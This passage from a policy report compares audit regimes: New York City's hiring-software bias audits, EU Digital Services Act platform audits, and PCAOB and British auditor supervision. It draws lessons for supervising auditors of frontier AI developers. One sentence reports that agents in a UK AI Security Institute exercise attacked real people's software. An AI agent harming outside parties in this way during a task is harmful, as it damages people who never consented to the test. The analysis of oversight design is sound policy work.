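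The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Still others may have decided that their software was exempt. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. One employer may therefore need an audit for a program that another can use without one. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a law firm's briefing, notes that employers fall outside the law if they make sure human managers play the main part in the decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

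Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't, because they don't know which employers had a duty to comply.

Some employers responded by abandoning the software. One told the researchers that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others did the same. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since the city doesn't require bias audits of human recruiters.

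### Audits that employers paid for and hid

The published results looked surprisingly good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8. Yet in a companion interview study, people in the audit business said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then didn't publish the audit.

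Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much bigger discrimination case. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers held back the worst results, but they know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began and didn't reply when asked about it.

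A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of work. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios. If 5% of all ratios were low and each audit had 15 independent ratios, 54% of audits would include a low one.

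The audits were often poor. When an employer has too little data about real applicants, the auditor may use artificial "test data". Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 whether or not the software discriminates. Auditors also disagreed about the formula for the impact ratio. No ratio should exceed 1, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did.

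Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose the software selects 45 of 100 women and half of the men, a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the software rejected them, the women's rate is 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio drops to 0.6. If the software selected all 50, the ratio rises to about 1.27.

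Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they admit is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Either way, a reader can't assume that a reported ratio of 0.9 is accurate.

### The Comptroller's review

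The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain. Almost two years after the law took effect, Gerchick and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one.

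The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reproduced by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The students had had the same problem. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which is one of the busiest auditors under the law and would probably get more work if enforcement were stricter.

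### Platform audits in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies have to publish their user numbers, and the European Commission designates the services that qualify, so the public knows which ones must be audited. There were 25 such services by 2025, and anyone could see that two of them, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December.

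The company hires and pays the auditor. For 12 months before and after the audit, the auditor may not sell the company other services related to what it audits. It also may not charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor must have proven technical expertise, but the company has to check this. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the rules set out the steps a company must take to verify its auditor's capability and independence.

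Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) take their method largely from accountancy. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis et al., 2024) notes that auditors must give a reasonable level of assurance. They must also consider inherent, control and detection risk, as financial auditors do. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round of audits, ranging from having a contact address for users to assessing "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health.

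An auditor can judge the company's compliance "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline, according to the text of the Act in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The company then has a month to report what it will do, and must justify any recommendation it rejects.

### What changed after the first round

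EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. The results were harsher than one might expect from auditors whose clients chose them. Compact (2026), a Dutch technology journal, reports that every audit except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

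| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion hardly changed because one failed obligation is enough to make it negative. A platform with a 6% chance of failing each of 100 independent obligations would pass them all in about one audit in 500. An AI audit law that used the same rule would give almost every developer a negative opinion, and readers would soon ignore such opinions.

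The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The percentages exclude obligations that auditors declined to judge. Four of the services were also new in the second round, and X had changed its auditor.

Negative conclusions about the software that recommends posts and videos fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% depending on the obligation. Several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors. But negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they had reported, and how to appeal.

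It isn't clear how much of the improvement the audits caused, because the Commission was also putting pressure on the platforms. It had sent 58 requests for information by the time KPMG wrote, and 15 of them had led to investigations. After such requests, TikTok withdrew a rewards programme and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive data. KPMG sells these audits, so it has some interest in showing that they work.

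Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the same two rounds and found no meaningful progress in how the platforms describe and address threats to elections. The proportion of positive audit conclusions still rose. Both findings can be true if auditors mainly check whether a company has a procedure for assessing risk.

Companies were still publishing the third round of reports at the start of December 2026. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Official guidelines also make it easier for an auditor to disagree with a client. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would endanger their privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor,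 FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant for the second year in a row.

### What auditors would not judge

Auditors were far more willing to judge whether services kept documents than whether they assessed risk properly. In the second round, 87% of services got a positive conclusion on the duty to keep documents about their risk assessments, but only 32% got one on the duty to carry out a proper assessment. On the latter, another 45% got comments, 5% got a negative conclusion, and for 18% the auditor reached no conclusion.

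For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". To find that a platform had broken this rule, an auditor would have had to decide what counts as critical. In the first round, according to Albert, at least three auditors instead recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do an assessment. This left the platforms to define much of the standard themselves.

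The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* describes a similar problem with the duty to let users label paid promotions. Auditors found all eight platforms in the comparison compliant, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested compliance more rigorously than others. Albert adds that auditors described their methods and evidence so vaguely that outsiders could rarely check them. He also works for the DSA Observatory, so these criticisms come from the same research group at the University of Amsterdam.

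Auditors were most cautious when the Commission was investigating the client. The European Contact Group, to which several big accounting firms belong, advised members not to give a conclusion on the obligations under investigation. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok therefore received no conclusion on their main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The firms say the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

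FTI ignored this advice when it audited X, which was under investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed the influence of its recommendation software, content moderation and advertising. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but didn't provide it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission might interpret the law differently.

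X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. KPMG found only positive conclusions for X in the second round, some with comments, although the overall opinion was still negative because of the many open investigations. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the Act doesn't require a company to keep the same one. But anyone who compared only the two sets of conclusions would think X had improved greatly.

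In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. The decision relied on X's internal documents and on evidence from campaign groups, according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* by Alaphilippe (2026), who works for one such group, EU DisinfoLab. The Commission can use audits as background, but its powers to demand documents seem to have mattered more in this case.

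### How the two laws compare with Illinois

| | New York City | EU | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the duty applies? | The employer | The Commission, using published user numbers | The developer, at least at first |
| How precise are the criteria? | An exact formula, but no pass mark | Exact for some duties, vague for systemic risk | As precise as the developer's own framework |
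| Who checks the auditor's competence? | Nobody regularly | The company that hires it | No official in advance |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing under this law | Recommendations, which the company can reject with reasons | A possible civil penalty |

On the first point, Illinois is closer to New York than to the EU. Outsiders can't verify how much computing power a developer used, so they can't tell whether a company that publishes no audit is breaking the law or is just below the threshold. Because only a handful of developers are likely to be covered, the state could avoid this problem of null compliance by publishing a list of them each year and requiring any large AI company not on the list to explain confidentially why it isn't covered.

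Precise criteria help, but they aren't enough. New York's formula fits on one line, yet auditors applied it differently and used random numbers as inputs, partly because nobody was reading the audits closely. If an official had rerun even one calculation in ten, auditors would have had a reason to be careful. The EU's experience with systemic risk shows that an auditor faced with a vague promise in a safety framework is likely to check that a procedure exists and recommend more documentation.

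Neither law makes a company fix what the auditor finds. New York's arguably encourages employers to hide bad results, because an employer that publishes a bad ratio risks a lawsuit, while one that hides it risks only a modest fine that the city has rarely tried to impose. Illinois could run into the same problem, because the report goes to the developer first. A developer that dislikes the report could claim it isn't final or hire another auditor. The auditor should therefore send the state a copy on the same day.

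An audit law should also say that an official investigation does not excuse the auditor from reaching a conclusion. After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, several authorities might investigate the developer for years, and under the European Contact Group's approach the public would get no opinion on the controls that had failed. The auditor could state what evidence it had seen and warn that the authorities might have more. A fixed term for the auditor would have stopped X from replacing FTI after one critical report.

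### Where the comparison with frontier models breaks down

Hiring software makes thousands of similar decisions, so an auditor can measure bias from past results. Platforms handle huge numbers of complaints and advertisements that an auditor can sample. No such record exists for the catastrophes that the Illinois Act is meant to prevent. In the European audits, auditors did worst on the assessment of systemic risk, which is the part that most resembles a frontier audit.

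Outsiders can also check a platform themselves. Anyone can open an account, report an illegal post and time the platform's reply, and campaign groups collected some of the evidence against X. Outsiders can't do this with a model that a developer uses only internally. A weak audit of a frontier developer would do more damage than a weak audit of X, because there would be less other evidence to correct it.

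Frontier developers should be easier to audit in some ways. Most New York employers rent their hiring software, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings. An AI developer controls its own models and records, so it can't blame a supplier for most gaps in the evidence. There are also far fewer developers than employers, so a small team of officials could read every report in full. New York's enforcement agency didn't know which employers to ask for reports, and could hardly have read them all if it had.

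## Supervising the auditors

New York's hiring auditors could use random numbers as data because no official was checking their work. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be checked by a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002. How the board works and how well it has withstood political pressure therefore matter to their proposal.

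### How the American audit regulator works

The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its five members and approves its rules, standards and budget. The PCAOB lists its main tasks as registering audit firms, setting the standards they must follow, inspecting their work, and disciplining those that break the rules. A firm must be registered to audit a listed American company, so revoking its registration bars it from those audits.

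The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least every three years. Inspectors examine only some of a firm's finished audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains that the firm then has 30 days to contest the draft report, and can later ask the SEC to review the final findings. The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection, but its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026) notes that criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret by law if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, though its clients may never learn what was wrong.

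Penalties range from fines to permanent bans. In June 2025 the PCAOB fined the Dutch member firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million for widespread misconduct in exams.

According to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), the PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million. A levy covers $306 million of that. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of the levy, and brokers pay the rest. Because listed companies and brokers pay the levy, an audit firm can't reduce the board's funding by withholding money, but the SEC can cut its budget.

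### What a deficiency means

The most widely used figure from these inspections is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB (2026) says in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially wrong, so the opinion may still have been right. An AI auditor would have a similar deficiency if it confirmed that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests after testing an old version, even if the current version blocks at least that share.

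Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms by year of inspection:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

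Inspectors choose audits largely because they look risky, so these figures don't show how common bad audits are overall. Other parts of the market do worse than the Big Four. The PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that inspectors examined in 2025.

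It isn't clear why the Big Four's rate fell so sharply in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that chance alone would produce such a drop only about once in 14,000 times, but this doesn't rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. It notes that the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date, and that the board published no study to explain the improvement. The drop also looks less strange over a longer period, since Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the Big Four's rate at only 12% in 2020.

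### How quickly the board has changed

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also halved members' salaries and cut the enforcement budget by 15%, according to Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team*. The new chairman, Jim Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

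Discipline slowed even before he arrived. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five afterwards. More than 98% of the year's penalties came before she left. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that in November 2026 the board carried out the largest mass revocation of registrations in its history, which could reflect tougher discipline or just an effort to clean up the register.

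The SEC may be taking over some of this work. It created a group to pursue auditors in March 2026, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that it could replace the board as the main enforcer. Auditors would not necessarily face more cases, since accounting and auditing enforcement fell by about 68% in 2025, according to Mondaq's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting And Accounting Unit In Enforcement Division* (2026).

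*What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the board has reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, one of which is named the Super Intelligence Unit. The board's legal powers cover only auditors of listed companies and brokers, so the new unit can't discipline an auditor for a bad AI safety audit.

Logothetis also wants to change what inspectors look at. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that inspectors learn too little about a firm from a small, non-random sample of its audits. He wants them to concentrate on the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises staff and settles disagreements, and to use individual audits to check whether those controls work. He pointed to Arthur Andersen, where people sometimes knew the right accounting answer but the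 firm didn't make sure it prevailed.

He is right that a bad system can produce many bad audits. But a firm can have excellent manuals that its staff ignore, and inspectors who read fewer audits would be less likely to notice. The board has also proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board planned to close the office that represents investors.

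### The British division of labour

Britain splits supervision between the accountants' institutes and a public regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The institutes train and license auditors, and inspect and discipline those who audit ordinary private companies. The FRC sets auditing standards, supervises the institutes, and inspects the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. It can take back work it has delegated to an institute.

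This saves public money and uses the profession's knowledge where a failure would do limited harm. But the FRC has its own weaknesses. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, John Kingman, who led a government review of the regulator, called it a "ramshackle house" and recommended replacing it with one that had stronger legal powers. Successive governments promised a replacement but never got the necessary law through Parliament. The FRC took more than five years after the collapse to fine KPMG £21 million for its Carillion audits.

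AI auditing has no institutes with a record of licensing people, and almost every frontier developer is important enough that a public regulator should oversee its audits directly. A British-style system for AI could leave training and ordinary exams to a professional body, once one exists, and leave inspection and serious discipline to the regulator.

### Whether inspection improves audits

The best evidence comes from foreign companies that list their shares in New York but use an auditor at home. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect these auditors. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors who were open to inspection with those who weren't. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

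Inspections began at different times for different auditors, which let Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) study the effect of inspection. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that those who left tended to do worse work than those who stayed.

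The published reports may matter less than the inspections. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found no sign that companies used the reports' findings to choose their auditors. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they rely on indirect signs such as warnings and earnings patterns. On balance the evidence favours inspection, although it comes from a field with settled standards and thousands of audits to compare.

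### Four designs for AI

| Design | Who writes the standards | Who can remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit "auditor of auditors" | The non-profit, with final government approval | The non-profit |
| AI Audit Standards Board | The board | Someone else, unless the law gives the board this power |
| Licensed private verifiers | The government sets the goal, and verifiers choose their methods | The government agency that licenses them |
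| Public auditors for sensitive work | Public bodies | The public body, for private firms doing the rest |

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit supervisor that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and, they hope, would innovate as quickly as the private sector. A body outside the civil service could also offer the higher salaries that AI specialists expect. The main objection is that a hostile government can weaken such a body within a year or two, as the PCAOB's recent history suggests. Lawmakers could make this harder by fixing the levy in the statute and giving members staggered terms. In the United States this would only partly work, because the Supreme Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection from dismissal in 2010. Requiring the supervisor to publish its reports would also help. Outsiders noticed the sudden fall in deficiencies only because the PCAOB has to publish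 its reports. An AI law could also require the supervisor to disclose how many draft findings it had dropped.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing more standards may do harm if they are inconsistent and nobody updates them. It proposes a permanent board to keep revising the standards and methods of AI audits, as comparable bodies do in aviation and nuclear energy. A single set of standards would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient one. However, a board that only writes rules may not find out that auditors are ignoring them. It should therefore be paired with an inspector that reports failures back to it. American accounting works roughly this way, with a private board writing the rules and the SEC enforcing them.

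In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023) propose a plan much like Fathom's, in which governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy services from one of these regulators, and officials wouldn't have to choose the tests. The main objection, which Scholl raises, is that verifiers will compete for customers by being lenient. Supporters rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, but officials can use that threat only if they can recognise lax work, which requires much of the expertise the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

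California's SB 813 is a weak version of this design. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a state agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's designation. The agency must consider failures to follow proper standards, false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each verifier must also report yearly on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

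These are sensible grounds for removing a verifier, but the Act doesn't set up inspections to find out when they apply. The agency might learn that a verifier had falsified a report only if someone complained. A verifier that loses its designation can stay in business, because developers aren't required to use a designated one. If a harmed person sues a developer, an audit under the Act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can't use it as a complete defence.

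*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine audit systems in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. A public tester can use classified information about weapons and doesn't depend on the audited company for business. Private firms could examine governance and security and do black-box tests under public supervision.

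According to the paper, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, but nuclear and medicines regulators already work on that scale. This is its response to the usual objection that governments can't recruit enough experts. Public testers can make mistakes, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when agents in one of its exercises attacked real people's software. If a government institute does part of a statutory audit, someone outside the institute should inspect that part too.

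The designs can be combined. An independent body could register and inspect private auditors, a government institute could run the weapons tests, and a standards board could learn from both. This would cost more than any single design, but a failure at one body would be less likely to disable the whole system.

### Letting the developers write the standards

Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should lead in setting standards. Developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and could probably agree on a test faster than a legislature. The history of accountancy partly supports this, since American auditors wrote their own auditing standards until the PCAOB took over in 2003.

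But those auditors wrote rules for their own work, whereas developers would write the rules by which others judge them. They could produce a weak standard even in good faith. If every developer's filter already blocks 95% of dangerous requests, they will all see 95% as a reasonable minimum, even if an expert on biological weapons would want 99.9%. Large developers might also favour paperwork that smaller rivals can't afford.

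If a committee has 12 members, five of them from developers, and needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a standard, the developers can block anything they dislike because the other seven members can't reach eight votes. SB 813 has a better arrangement, because the company engineers in its working groups only advise the agency, which makes the decision. An oversight body could also publish what each company asked for and explain which requests it accepted.

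*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Auditors could capture an AI oversight body as easily as developers could, because the same few people would move between the audit firms, the developers and the oversight body. Congress tried to limit this at the PCAOB by requiring exactly two of the five members to be certified accountants, and by letting an accountant chair the board only after five years out of practice. Logothetis meets that condition. An AI law could likewise limit how many members have worked for a developer or an audit firm, and require all members to sell their AI shares.

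The supervisor's staff need rules as well. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges after people it had hired from the PCAOB obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. The firm used the lists to improve its working papers before the inspectors arrived.

### How to inspect an AI audit

With about ten developers, an inspector could examine every audit every year. If an inspection takes a tenth of the work of a 20-person-year audit, ten inspections take 20 person-years and cost about $6 million, or $600,000 per developer if split equally. But ten audits are too few to estimate a deficiency rate precisely. If one of the ten is deficient, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2% to 40%. The inspector should therefore describe what went wrong in each audit instead of ranking the firms.

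The most direct way for an inspector to check an audit is to rerun some of its tests. Larkfield's imaginary auditor reported that the filter stopped 1,936 of 2,000 dangerous requests. If an inspector resends a random 200 of them, about six should get through. If 20 do, chance is not a plausible explanation. The auditor may have misreported the result, or the developer may have changed the filter since. The inspector can find out which only if someone has kept the exact model, filter, tools and settings, so the law should make the developer preserve them until the inspection is over.

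Long agent tests are expensive, but the inspector needs to repeat only a sample. At $168 a run, 50 runs cost $8,400. Repeating tests doesn't show whether they were good tests, so the inspector should also write some new ones.

The working papers should show how the auditor got from the evidence to the opinion. Larkfield's auditor said that employees had used an untested model for 19 days. Access logs the auditor collected would be strong evidence for that figure, but if it came from a manager's email, the auditor should have checked it. The inspector can also see who chose the interviewees, and whether a biologist's objection in a draft was removed from the final report without a stated reason.

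Auditors sometimes alter such papers. In 2022 the FRC fined KPMG £14.4 million because staff had given inspectors false information about two audits, one of them Carillion's, including meeting minutes they had written after the event. AI auditors could guard against suspicion of altering their papers by sending the oversight body a hash of all their working papers on the day they sign. The hash would expose any later change, and the body wouldn't have to store the secrets in them.

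Incidents provide another check, but a serious incident doesn't prove that the audit was bad. Larkfield's auditor disclosed that some dangerous requests get past the filter. The inspector should ask whether the incident involved something the auditor claimed to have examined, and whether the evidence available at the time pointed to it. Judging firms by incident counts alone would be unfair. Suppose two firms each sign 15 opinions over three years, and serious incidents follow two of the first firm's opinions and five of the second's. Even if the firms were equally good, the second would do at least that much worse by chance about one time in five.

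### Recognition between states and countries

A developer that sells its models worldwide could face several compulsory audits of the same systems. If four jurisdictions each required a separate audit of 20 person-years, ten developers would need 800 person-years annually, far more than the field can supply. If three of the jurisdictions instead accepted the fourth's audit and each added two person-years for local rules, the total would be 260.

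A state can accept another state's licence to practise without accepting its audit reports. American states do this with accountants, who can usually work for clients in other states without a second licence. SB 813 goes further by requiring the agency to allow, as far as practicable, the reuse of audits that companies have prepared for substantially similar requirements. A regulator could also accept an audit's evidence but not its opinion. For example, a British regulator could use an American auditor's test results and decide for itself whether the filter was good enough.

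Developers may choose the most lenient jurisdiction and expect every other country to accept the result. A country should therefore recognize foreign audits only if it can inspect the auditors' work. China kept American inspectors from seeing its auditors' papers for years. In 2020 Congress threatened to force Chinese companies off American stock exchanges, and in 2022 the inspectors got access. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined.

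Access to working papers will be harder to arrange in AI, because the papers may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards or steal its weights. Governments might let each other's inspectors read the papers in the country where the audit took place, without taking copies. Allies could probably agree to this fairly soon. Recognition between the United States and China would need the much stricter checks of AAL-4, which don't exist yet.

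### Firms too important to punish

An oversight body may hesitate to revoke the licence of a firm that nobody can replace. Prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen in 2002 with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. That same year, KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors had reason to fear reducing the four big audit firms to three, and they let KPMG avoid a trial in return for $456 million and changes to its business.

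If a firm that audits five of the ten AI developers closed, half the audits could stop, and its rivals would have to find about 100 extra person-years of capacity at once. A legislature could limit each firm to three developers, which would reduce the shortfall to 60 person-years. But a firm with only three clients depends heavily on each of them, so the limit makes sense only if someone other than the developers appoints and pays the auditors.

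The oversight body also needs penalties short of closure. It can ban the lead auditor, make the audit firm pay for another firm to repeat the work, or stop the audit firm from taking new clients. In 2023, German regulators barred EY from accepting new audits of listed companies and other important clients for two years because of its work for Wirecard. EY kept its existing clients, so no company was suddenly without an auditor.

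The law should make it practical to close an audit firm in the worst cases. Audit firms could keep their working papers in a form that a competitor can take over, and the regulator could have the power to move whole teams to another firm under new management. A government institute could run the most urgent tests in the meantime. Some audits would still be late, and the developer's public record should then state that the developer has no current audit opinion.
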